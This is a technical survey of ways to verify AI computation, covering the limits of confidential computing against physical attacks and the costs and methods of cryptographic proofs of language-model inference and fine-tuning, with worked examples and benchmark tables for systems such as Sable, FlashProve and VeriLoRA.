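In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's current protections. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel also says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope.

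AMD has made an exception for another flaw that requires physical access, even though it considers that attack out of scope too. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for several server processors, released in December 2025. But The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another successful physical attack in September 2026.

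Intel and AMD do not promise that confidential computing protects against the physical attacks shown in 2025. Some descriptions of the technology claim more than the manufacturers do. Asad and Grunseid, for example, write that it protects data from people with physical access to the machine, which is true of only some kinds of tampering.

In a guarded data center, this limitation may be acceptable. An attacker would have to get past the guards or work there, and the company running it has contracts and a reputation to lose. Confidential mode still protects customers from hackers who take over the server remotely and from administrators who misuse their accounts. But attestation does not prove where a machine is, so customers need another reason to believe it is in the guarded building.

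In a permissionless network, the peer whose work needs checking also has physical access to the machine. This anonymous owner has plenty of time to tamper with it unobserved, and may earn rewards for work it never did. A threat model that excludes physical attacks therefore leaves out the participant the network has most reason to suspect. Attestation can still make cheating harder, but the network should also spot-check results. Spot checks can expose false work, but they cannot protect secret weights, because an owner who copies the weights can still return correct results.

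## Checking inference with cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without trusting the chip's manufacturer, the machine's owner or a committee of other peers. The prover runs the model and produces a certificate, which the verifier checks against a published commitment to the weights, without repeating the computation or needing the weights themselves. Physical access to the machine does not help a dishonest peer, because the check relies on mathematics alone. But by their developers' figures, the leading systems of November 2026 take about 40 to 90 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it.

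### Turning the model into exact arithmetic

A cryptographic proof requires a computation with exactly one correct result. Ordinary inference can give different results because of rounding, so the prover uses an integer version of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines such a version for the Qwen family of language models. Its weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and it rounds every intermediate result by a fixed rule.

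Each rounding becomes an equation. Suppose a layer adds up its products to get 1,003, and the model then divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The prover supplies a quotient q = 63 and a remainder u = 3, and has to show that

1,003 + 8 = 16 × q + u, with 0 ≤ u < 16

Adding 8, half of 16, makes the division round to the nearest whole number instead of down. Only one pair of whole numbers meets both conditions, so the prover cannot choose a different result.

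Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps values small. Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. Modular arithmetic makes fraud possible because different whole numbers can count as equal, as 20 and 3 do modulo 17. Solberg prevents this by showing for every step that the numbers stay too small to wrap around the prime.

### Committing to the weights and intermediate values

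The prover commits to the weights once per model and to all the intermediate values once per proof. Before committing to each list of numbers, Sable expands it with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's value at twice as many points. A Merkle tree then combines the recorded values into a short commitment. Two lists that differ in even one number disagree at more than half of the points, so the verifier can expose a change by checking a few points at random. If the prover committed to the original list instead, the same check would probably miss a single altered number.

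### Proving matrix products by sumcheck

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. Take the lists a = (1, 3, 2, 5) and b = (1, 2, 3, 5). The prover claims that

1×1 + 3×2 + 2×3 + 5×5 = 38

1. The prover splits each list in half and blends the halves with a variable X, so that X = 0 gives the first half and X = 1 the second. List a becomes (1 + X, 3 + 2X) and b becomes (1 + 2X, 2 + 3X). The prover multiplies the matching entries, adds them up and sends the result, g(X) = 7 + 16X + 8X².
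2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 31 = 38. It then picks a random number, say 2, and calculates g(2) = 71.
3. With X = 2, the lists are (3, 7) and (5, 8), half their original length. The prover now has to show that 3×5 + 7×8 = 71. It blends the halves again and sends h(X) = (3 + 4X)(5 + 3X) = 15 + 29X + 12X².
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 56 = 71, picks another random number, say 3, and calculates h(3) = 210.
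5. One number remains in each list, 15 and 14, and 15 × 14 = 210.

The verifier gets the last two numbers from the commitments. For example, the 15 equals 2×1 − 3×3 − 4×2 + 6×5. The multipliers 2, −3, −4 and 6 depend only on the verifier's random choices, so the prover cannot adjust them.

If the prover had claimed 40, it would have needed a different polynomial in the first step, such as 7 + 16X + 10X². At X = 2 this gives 79 instead of 71, so the next round would start with another false claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false claim can lead to a true one in the next round only if the verifier picks one of those points. Sable draws the verifier's points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers.

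A sumcheck over 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. To check a whole matrix product, the verifier asks for a random mixture of all its entries, which is again a single sum. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix ordinarily takes about m × k × n multiplications, but the prover needs only about m × k + k × n operations for the sumcheck. For 4,096 tokens, multiplying by one of the 5,120 × 27,648 matrices in Qwen2.5-32B takes 580 billion multiplications, while the sumcheck takes roughly 160 million operations, so most of the prover's work is outside the sumcheck.

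### Proving other functions by table lookup

Models also use functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to write as sums and products. The integer model reads their values from a fixed table, and the prover has to show that every pair of input and output it used is in the table. A method called LogUp does this with fractions. For lookups a₁ to a_N and table entries v, where the prover used entry v a total of m(v) times,

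1 ÷ (Z − a₁) + … + 1 ÷ (Z − a_N) = sum over all v of m(v) ÷ (Z − v)

Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. At Z = 10, both sides equal 0.45. If the prover had looked up a 3, the left side would contain 1 ÷ (Z − 3). The right side has no such term, so the two sides would differ at almost every random Z. To check input-output pairs, the prover first combines each pair into one number using random multipliers. The condition 0 ≤ u < 16 in the rounding example is also a lookup, in a table of the integers from 0 to 15.

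But modulo a prime p, a false fraction repeated p times adds up to zero and disappears from the equation. This is a practical danger because a 16,384-token computation in Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of about a billion and checks each chunk separately.

### Opening the commitments

The sumchecks and lookups reduce the whole computation to claims about a few mixtures of committed numbers, like the 15 and 14 in the example. The prover supports these claims by opening the commitments, which means revealing the encoded lists at randomly chosen points, with enough of the Merkle tree to show that the values match the commitment.

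The prover and verifier do not have to exchange messages. At every step where the verifier would pick a random number, the prover calculates one by hashing everything it has written so far. The prover cannot predict the hash before fixing what it has written, and anyone can recalculate the hashes later to check the proof.

A model generates its answer one token at a time, but the proof can cover the whole text in one pass, as a spot check does. A proof of a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer covers 4,607 positions, because the model never takes the last token as input.

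### Why proving takes so much longer than computing

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, trace the extra time to four causes. The first is the arithmetic. AI chips have special circuits, called tensor cores, for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proofs use larger numbers, of 31 to 64 bits in newer systems and about 256 bits in some older ones, and until very recently provers did not use the tensor cores.

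The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers. At 4 bytes each, they take up 2.4 terabytes, more than 70 times the size of the model's 8-bit weights. Encoding and hashing this much data is slow. Xia and colleagues cite a case where committing to 1.1 gigabytes of data and proving one statement about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

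Finally, the data does not fit in the chip's memory, so the prover has to move it in and out or recalculate it. Sable makes two passes through the model, one layer at a time, and recalculates the values it could not keep.

Long texts increase this overhead because Sable needs a committed number and a lookup for every pair of tokens that attention relates. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate 4,096-token texts, but 398 seconds to prove one 16,384-token text.

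### Measurements from small networks to 13 billion parameters

The first systems proved inference for small image classifiers. zkCNN applied sumcheck to them in 2021, and the start-up Modulus Labs published benchmarks of general-purpose proof systems on small networks in 2023. ZKML, published in 2024, translates a model into equations for a general-purpose proof system and optimizes their layout.

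zkLLM (2024) combined sumcheck with lookups designed for language models. Xia and colleagues list its time for a 13-billion-parameter model as 803 seconds on one A100, for a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens. By the 2 × P rule, that pass takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. An A100 at half its peak 16-bit speed would finish it in a third of a second, so the proof took over 2,000 times as long as the computation.

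Two later systems ran on ordinary server processors with much smaller models. zkGPT (2025) took 21.8 seconds to prove one pass through the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Xia and colleagues inferred from the size of the matrices that the text was probably only 32 tokens long. DeepProve proves a whole generated text at once, at up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. Both models are more than a hundred times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, so these rates do not indicate how fast DeepProve would be with a model of that size.

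The company Attestable advertises 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which would match the best systems. But according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable had not named its proof system by August 2026 or released anything that would let others repeat the test, so its figure is not a safe basis for an estimate.

### Sable and FlashProve

Sable runs on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving the same number of tokens took 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 84.7 seconds for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The proof covers every token of the answer, the stopping rule, and the random choice of tokens, so the server cannot cut an answer short. The random seed depends on a number that the client supplies, which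 prevents the server from choosing the seed itself, although it could still refuse requests until it gets a favorable one.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second by batching 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. A full batch takes about 3.7 minutes, so a customer may wait that long for a proof, although each text's share of the chip time is only 9.2 seconds.

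By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one new token, the one that follows the 1,024-token text. Checking a 500-token answer one token at a time would take 500 proofs and more than an hour of chip time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, but its test is looser than checking that each token had the highest score. Neither setting checks random sampling. Solberg notes that if a provider cuts an answer short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter answer.

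### Time per parameter and token

Dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens makes the systems easier to compare. For zkLLM,

803 seconds ÷ (13 billion × 2,048) = 30.2 picoseconds

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. For FlashProve, the table counts only active parameters.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
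|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124M | Server processor | 32 (inferred) | 21.8 s | 5,500 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124M | Server processor | Whole generated text | 0.34 s per token | 2,800 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270M | Server processor | Whole generated text | 0.70 s per token | 2,600 |
| zkLLM | 13B | 1 A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
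| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 0.75 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 H100 | 1,024, in batches of 24 | 9.2 s per text | 0.56 |

Proving is 40 to 64 times faster with Sable than with zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a newer chip. Unlike Sable, zkLLM and FlashProve keep the weights secret.

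The measure works less well for mixture-of-experts models. Sable's time for Qwen3-30B-A3B is about 0.7 picoseconds counting all 30 billion parameters and about 6 picoseconds counting only the active ones. Solberg finds that Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter as FlashProve on these models, though the two are about equal when Sable proves an ordinary model.

### What the proof time is compared with

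Solberg's ratio of 41 to 50 compares the proof with Sable's own software for running the integer model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as long per GPU as vLLM, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Sable's lower ratio may not mean lower overhead, because the baselines differ. FlashProve's baseline, vLLM, is a fast commercial-grade program, running the model in 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s and only processing prompts, which takes far less chip time per token than generating an answer.

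The choice of baseline can change the ratio by a factor of 40. The table uses Solberg's measurements of serving speed for a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer on the same graphics card. The proof would take about 104 seconds if proving time grows in proportion to length. SGLang ran the model with 8-bit weights.

| Baseline | Chip time per request | Proof time ÷ chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Sable's software, one request at a time | 19.8 s | 5 |
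| Sable's software, 32 requests at once | 2.4 s | 43 |
| SGLang, 32 requests at once | 1.4 s | 74 |
| SGLang, processing the prompt only (92.5 s proof) | 0.46 s | 201 |

The last row is the closest match to FlashProve's baseline, and on that basis Sable's overhead is two to three times FlashProve's. For a customer who wants proof of complete answers from a busy service, 74 is the best of these estimates. Solberg's 6.4 cents implies a GPU price of about $2.50 per hour. At that price, computing the answer costs a tenth of a cent and proving it costs 7 cents.

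Sable's range of 41 to 50 also does not fit one of Solberg's own measurements. Its software processed a 4,096-token prompt in 1.24 seconds, which would make the ratio 75, so the range probably comes from other timings.

A provider can reduce the average overhead by proving only some answers. If clients randomly choose 1 percent of answers for proof after receiving them, the proofs add 74 percent to the cost of serving all the answers with SGLang. Clients then have to rely on deposits or reputation for the unproven answers.

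### Running the exact model

The proof covers the integer model, so a provider has to serve that model or accept that some answers will not match the proof. Serving it is slower. With 32 requests at once, Sable's software generated tokens at 79 percent of SGLang's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. For the request in the table, the overall factor is 1.72, which applies to every answer, including those the provider never proves. Proving 1 percent of answers would add 0.74, bringing the total overhead factor to about 2.5.

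The integer model is also less accurate. On Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg measured a perplexity 8.3 percent higher than with the original 16-bit weights (lower perplexity means a model predicts text better). Ordinary 8-bit floating-point arithmetic raised it by only 0.7 percent. The integer model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. The integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points lower on MMLU, and 1.7 and 1.4 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Allowing more bits for part of the attention calculation would remove about a third of the perplexity increase on Qwen2.5-32B, but proving would take an estimated 30 to 68 percent longer.

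FlashProve's developers have not published scores on such tests. They compared its integer model with the 16-bit version on two sets of text and found that the most likely token differed at 6.8 percent of positions in one set and 9.4 percent in the other. If a provider served the 16-bit model and the differences were independent, a 20-token answer would have at least a 75 percent chance of containing a token that the strict test rejects.

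*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the integer model. The provider runs its usual software and records intermediate results. A proof then shows, for a random sample of the steps, that each result lies within normal rounding error of the correct one. The project is separate from Anthropic's, despite its name.

A sample of this kind has to be larger than in an ordinary spot check because the prover derives the random choice from a hash and can retry in private until the sample misses the false steps. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of successful cheating to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half of the work is false, one attempt with a sample of k steps succeeds with probability 0.5ᵏ, so k has to be 105. The method draws three such samples, or 315 steps in total. Catching a provider that falsifies only a tenth of the work takes 2,073 steps in total.

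At the default setting, a provider could therefore skip almost half the work and still pass. The number of samples does not depend on the length of the answer, so the method should save the most on long answers from large models. Song has not yet shown this saving with a complete proof for a large model. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model at a weaker security setting took 450 seconds of GPU time.

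### Keeping the weights secret

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the weights, each Sable proof reveals encoded weights at 153 random places in every column of the commitment. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs, which one GPU could produce in 20 days. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

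FlashProve hides the weights with random masking, which limits how often the provider can reuse a commitment. One commitment takes 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests, so making commitments adds almost nothing to the average time per proof.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights only from the verifier. The machine that generates the proof needs the weights, so a company still cannot keep a model secret if an anonymous peer runs it. Proofs suit a network in which peers run public models, or a company that runs its own secret model and wants to convince outsiders that it ran the model correctly.

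### Memory, proof size and checking time

FlashProve and Sable each need only one GPU, but they pass the weights and intermediate values through ordinary memory, so they need far more of it than most volunteers' home computers have.

| | Main memory | Size of one proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13B | – | Under 200 kB | – |
| DeepProve, small models | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Up to 188 GB | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |
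| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | 260 to 290 GB | 18.8 MB | 21 s on one thread, 17 s on 24 |

At 60 megabits per second, a peer would take 19 seconds to upload the 141-megabyte Sable proof and 2.5 seconds to upload FlashProve's. Both uploads take much less time than making the proofs, but Sable's proof is far too large to attach to every answer in a chat. Solberg regards the present version as a tool for auditors and plans to shrink the proof by making a second proof that the first one is valid. zkLLM's proofs are much smaller because it commits to data with elliptic curves instead of hashes, but elliptic curves require the slow 256-bit arithmetic.

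Checking a proof is slow by the standards of cryptographic certificates, but the verifier doesn't need a GPU. With FlashProve, the client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once instead of hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

A mistake in the verifier's code could let false proofs pass. FlashProve's developers reduced this risk by using Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's security and to write a slow reference verifier. Pogorelec reports that the reference verifier agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand.

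Several machines can share the work of proving, which shortens the customer's wait but does not reduce the total computation. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer of the model, so different machines can make the proofs at the same time once the forward pass is complete. Checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.

### What better hardware could save

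Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the operation taking the most time depends on the proof system and the length of the input. This limits how much a chip specialized for one operation can help. If a prover spends half its time on sumcheck, a chip that makes sumcheck ten times as fast makes the whole proof only 1.8 times as fast. Xia and colleagues also reviewed twenty accelerators for cryptographic proofs. Only three had been tested on machine learning, all on image networks, so the advertised speedups are a poor guide to how much the accelerators would speed up proofs for language models.

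More memory could help as much as faster arithmetic. Xia and colleagues found that some proofs run out of memory before the speed of moving data becomes the limit. Sable's 16,384-token proof already uses 72 of its card's 96 gibibytes. A card with more memory could handle longer texts or more of them at once, which would help because some of the work does not grow with the amount of text. In proofs of fine-tuning, opening the commitments to the weights took almost the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048. Sharing work between texts also helped Sable, which proved four together in 32 percent less time than one by one.

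Changes to the model could also reduce proving work. Attention accounts for about half of Sable's proving work on long texts, and in some current models most layers already attend only to nearby earlier tokens. Solberg expects this design to remove most of the token pairs that the prover has to handle. One improvement to the sumcheck, by contrast, would save only an estimated 2 to 4 percent.

Faster general-purpose chips won't necessarily lower the overhead factor, because they also speed up the inference it is measured against. Doubling a chip's tensor-core speed alone would raise the factor, because inference would run faster while the proof took almost as long as before.

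## Checking training with cryptographic proofs

A proof of inference covers one pass through a model with fixed weights. Training changes the weights at every step, so a proof of training must show that the trainer calculated each change correctly, from the right data and in the right order. The main systems for large language models prove fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small amount of extra training. In the best documented of these systems, proving a training step takes roughly 1,000 times as long as performing it. A trainer can avoid most of this work by proving something weaker, such as how well the finished model performs.

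### What the proof has to cover

Call the weights θ, the optimizer's stored data s and the batch of text d. Every training step repeats the same calculation, f, with new inputs:

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ)

A complete proof covers five things.

1. The forward pass, as in inference, and the loss.
2. The backward pass. Suppose a weight is 3, its input is 2 and the gradient arriving from the layer above is 5. The gradient for the weight is 2 × 5 = 10, and the layer below receives 3 × 5 = 15. With whole layers, both calculations are matrix products, so sumcheck can handle them. Activation functions need extra lookup tables for their slopes.
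3. The optimizer's update. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter and divides one by the square root of the other, so the prover has to account for a division and a square root per trained parameter.
4. The data. The trainer commits to the dataset in advance and shows that each batch contains the texts that an agreed rule selects. Otherwise it could leave out some texts or add others.
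5. The links between steps. The weights and optimizer data at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, or the trainer could alter the model between two valid steps.

The proof must also fix the starting weights. If they secretly came from earlier training, the proof covers only what happened afterwards. A trainer can rule this out by generating the starting weights from a public random seed.

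A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights and the data. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier still has to know which calculation to check, so the proof does not hide the training method, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

### Joining the steps into one proof

Proving each of DeepSeek v3's roughly 235,000 training steps separately would leave the verifier with that many proofs to check. Recursion reduces them to one by having each proof also cover the check of the previous proof. The second proof shows that the trainer performed step 2 correctly and that the first proof passed its check. The third does the same for step 3 and the second proof, so the last proof covers the whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes Kaizen, a system that extends its proof after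 every step, so the trainer does not have to fix the number of steps in advance.

Folding takes less computation because the prover merges two claims into one claim of the same form and proves only the merged claim at the end, rather than proving a full check at every step. Suppose the prover has committed to the secret numbers (3, 4) and claims that the first plus twice the second is 11. For the next step, it has committed to (5, 1) and claims that the same formula gives 7. The verifier picks a random number, such as 10, and the prover adds 10 times the second claim to the first. The merged numbers are (53, 14) and the merged total is 81, which is correct because 53 + 2 × 14 = 81. If the prover had falsely claimed 8 in the second step, the merged total would be 91 and the check would fail. Training also multiplies secret numbers together, and for those equations the prover must commit to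 a correction term before it learns the random number.

Combining proofs saves work for the verifier, but the prover still has to prove every step. Several machines can share that work if the trainer saves the model's state during training. *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, combines proofs from different layers and steps without having to generate them in order.

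### From small networks to billions of parameters

Early systems proved the training of simple statistical models and small image classifiers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that zkDL took less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11.

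Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. VeriLoRA trains adapters for only one type of matrix in each layer, using plain gradient descent.

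*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the process. Its system proves AdamW updates and commits to the sources, licenses and preprocessing of the data. It also proves that the trainer followed the rule for selecting batches, and can hide which texts were used. Folding produces a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes. The system uses approximations to make the calculation easier to prove, and these raised perplexity by 2 to 3 percent.

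The table also includes measurements by Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped develop VeriLoRA. Each VeriLoRA step trains on a single text.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove one step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, developers' figures | 3B to 13B | Not reported | 1 A100 | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s |
| VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues | 7B | 64 | 1 A100 | 38 s | 12 s |
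| VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues | 7B | 2,048 | 1 A100 | 253 s | 40 s |
| VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues | 13B | 64 | 1 A100 | 45 s | 13 s |
| VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues | 13B | 2,048 | 1 A100 | 327 s | 47 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not reported | 2,048 | 2 to 4 GPUs | 16.8–31.2 s | Under 0.2 s for the final proof |

Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks about ten times as fast as VeriLoRA, but the comparison means little because the size of Verifiable Fine-Tuning's model is unknown. If its GPUs were as fast as A100s running at half peak speed, its overhead would be 90 to 340 times for a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 to 2,400 times for a 1-billion-parameter model.

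### Why small adapters are cheaper to prove

The base model never changes during LoRA training, so the prover can commit to it once and reuse the commitment at every step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this commitment took VeriLoRA 232 seconds, almost as long as proving a 2,048-token step. Full fine-tuning would change all the weights, so the prover would have to commit to them again after each step. With AdamW, it would also have to commit to two running averages, each as large as the weights. At the same speed, the three commitments would take about 700 seconds per step.

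Full training also requires a gradient and an optimizer update for every weight, while LoRA requires them only for the adapter weights. Gradients must still pass through LoRA's frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

The advantage shrinks when each step trains on more text, because the work of making the new commitments is spread over all the tokens in a batch. In Xia and colleagues' measurements of the 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6 seconds for 64 tokens and 55 seconds for 2,048. Pretraining uses far larger batches. If a prover needed as many intermediate values per token as Sable does for a long text in Qwen2.5-32B, one of DeepSeek v3's 63-million-token batches would produce about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ of them. The weights and AdamW's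 averages would add 2 × 10¹² numbers, less than 0.1 percent as many.

### Checking the factor of 1,000

According to Xia and colleagues, the timings reported by Liao and colleagues put VeriLoRA's overhead at a factor of about 1,000. Xia and colleagues measured a factor of 11,100 for the 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. That measurement implies that an ordinary training step takes 23 milliseconds, which is impossible for the whole model on an A100. LoRA needs about 4 FLOP per parameter and token, or 5.7 × 10¹³ FLOP for this step, which takes 184 milliseconds even at the chip's peak speed. At half the peak speed, the step takes 0.37 seconds and the overhead factor is about 690.

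The 23 milliseconds would be plausible for one of the model's 32 layers. The proving time may also cover only one layer, as in the same researchers' test of zkLLM, where proving one layer's forward pass took 47.8 seconds. If VeriLoRA's 253 seconds cover all 32 layers, it proved the forward and backward passes in 8 seconds per layer, six times as fast as zkLLM proved the forward pass alone. If they cover one layer, the factor of 11,100 is right and a complete step would take more than two hours to prove. Liao and colleagues present their times as totals for whole models, which supports the lower factor. A factor of 1,000 is a reasonable working figure, but it could be ten times too low.

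The formulas in *zkLoRA* also contain a mistake. Each layer's attention output reaches the next layer both directly and through another set of weights, but the printed gradient omits the direct path. A proof shows only that the trainer followed the stated formulas, so someone still has to check that the formulas are right.

### Extending the estimate to pretraining

At 1,000 times the original computation, proving a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take

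1,000 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁸ FLOP

or, more precisely, as much chip time as a training run of that size, since provers mostly use integer arithmetic. A cluster of 300,000 H100s, each achieving 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, could do the training in 23 hours. The proof would occupy the same cluster for 2.6 years. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the training would cost $17 million and the proof $17 billion.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies a factor measured on adapters, one text and one GPU to a run that updates every weight with large batches on thousands of chips. Better proof systems could reduce the overhead considerably. VeriLoRA uses the same kind of slow elliptic-curve arithmetic as zkLLM and takes 12 to 18 picoseconds per parameter and token, while Sable and FlashProve prove inference in 0.5 to 0.75 picoseconds. Full training needs about three times as much matrix arithmetic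 as a forward pass, but this raises both the proving time and the ordinary computing time, so a training prover as efficient as the best inference provers might have an overhead factor of 70 to 200, the range for those provers when the baseline only processes prompts. The proof for the 10²⁵-FLOP run would then take two to six months on the same cluster and cost $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion.

The main obstacle to carrying over these improvements is precision. Training changes the weights in many small steps, but if they are whole numbers, as Sable's are, rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. A weight of 50 that should grow by 0.01 at each step would still be 50 after 1,000 steps. The prover could store the weights more precisely, but would then need larger numbers and more lookups. Xia and colleagues list the accuracy of training in proof-friendly number formats as an open question.

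Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. But Xia and colleagues, who cite the paper as *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, describe the proposal as a research agenda. It relies on committing to the training data and calculations in real time and on observing the traffic between machines. Building devices that can do this at full network speed is one of its open problems.

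### Proving the result instead of the training

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving each step by testing the finished model.

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result without revealing the weights.

The commitment comes before the texts, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to fit them. The proof requires only forward passes, so the compute it takes does not depend on the length of the training run. An auditor can use the proof to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, test its performance on a particular task, or measure how its loss differs between two groups of people. An unusually low loss on a private document may mean that the model memorized it.

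Liang and colleagues report times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, each with 512 tokens. These times are for the main operations, measured separately, rather than for a complete proof. A reliable audit would also need many texts. Testing the largest model on 1,000 of them would take 36 hours at this speed, or about an hour at FlashProve's rate.

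The proof does not show which data the trainer used, how many training steps it ran or how much computation it used. The trainer may have copied the weights from another company. A good average result also does not rule out a hidden behavior that the test texts never trigger. Customers need a separate proof of inference, tied to the same commitment, to know they are using the model that passed.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, keep the link to the data by proving that the model is close to the best possible one for a committed dataset. For simple models, the loss can have the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. If its curvature is at least μ in every direction,

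distance to the best weights ≤ length of the gradient ÷ μ

so one gradient calculated on the whole dataset can replace the record of training. With a gradient of length 0.01 and μ = 0.5, the weights are within 0.02 of the best ones. This bound does not work for large neural networks, whose loss has many low points.

### Proving randomly chosen steps

A trainer can also commit to every step and prove only a random sample that the verifier picks afterwards. VeriML and zkMLaaS, two early systems, did this for simple models. The table shows the computation needed for the proofs as a share of the training computation, for an assumed run of 235,000 steps.

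| Share of steps proved | Added cost at 1,000× | Added cost at 100× | Chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1% of steps | Chance of catching one false step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 21% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 100% | Over 99.99% | 1% |

Checking a small sample exposes widespread skipping but rarely a single false step, as with audits that repeat the work. The commitments also add overhead. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values and later repeats a sample of the work in trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent and stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-parameter model.

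Proving a sampled training step takes about a thousand times as much computation as repeating it, so proofs are worth considering mainly when the trainer will not let any checker see the weights and data. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a plan for monitoring AI chips, proposes evaluating samples in facilities with no outside connection instead, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option if they mature.

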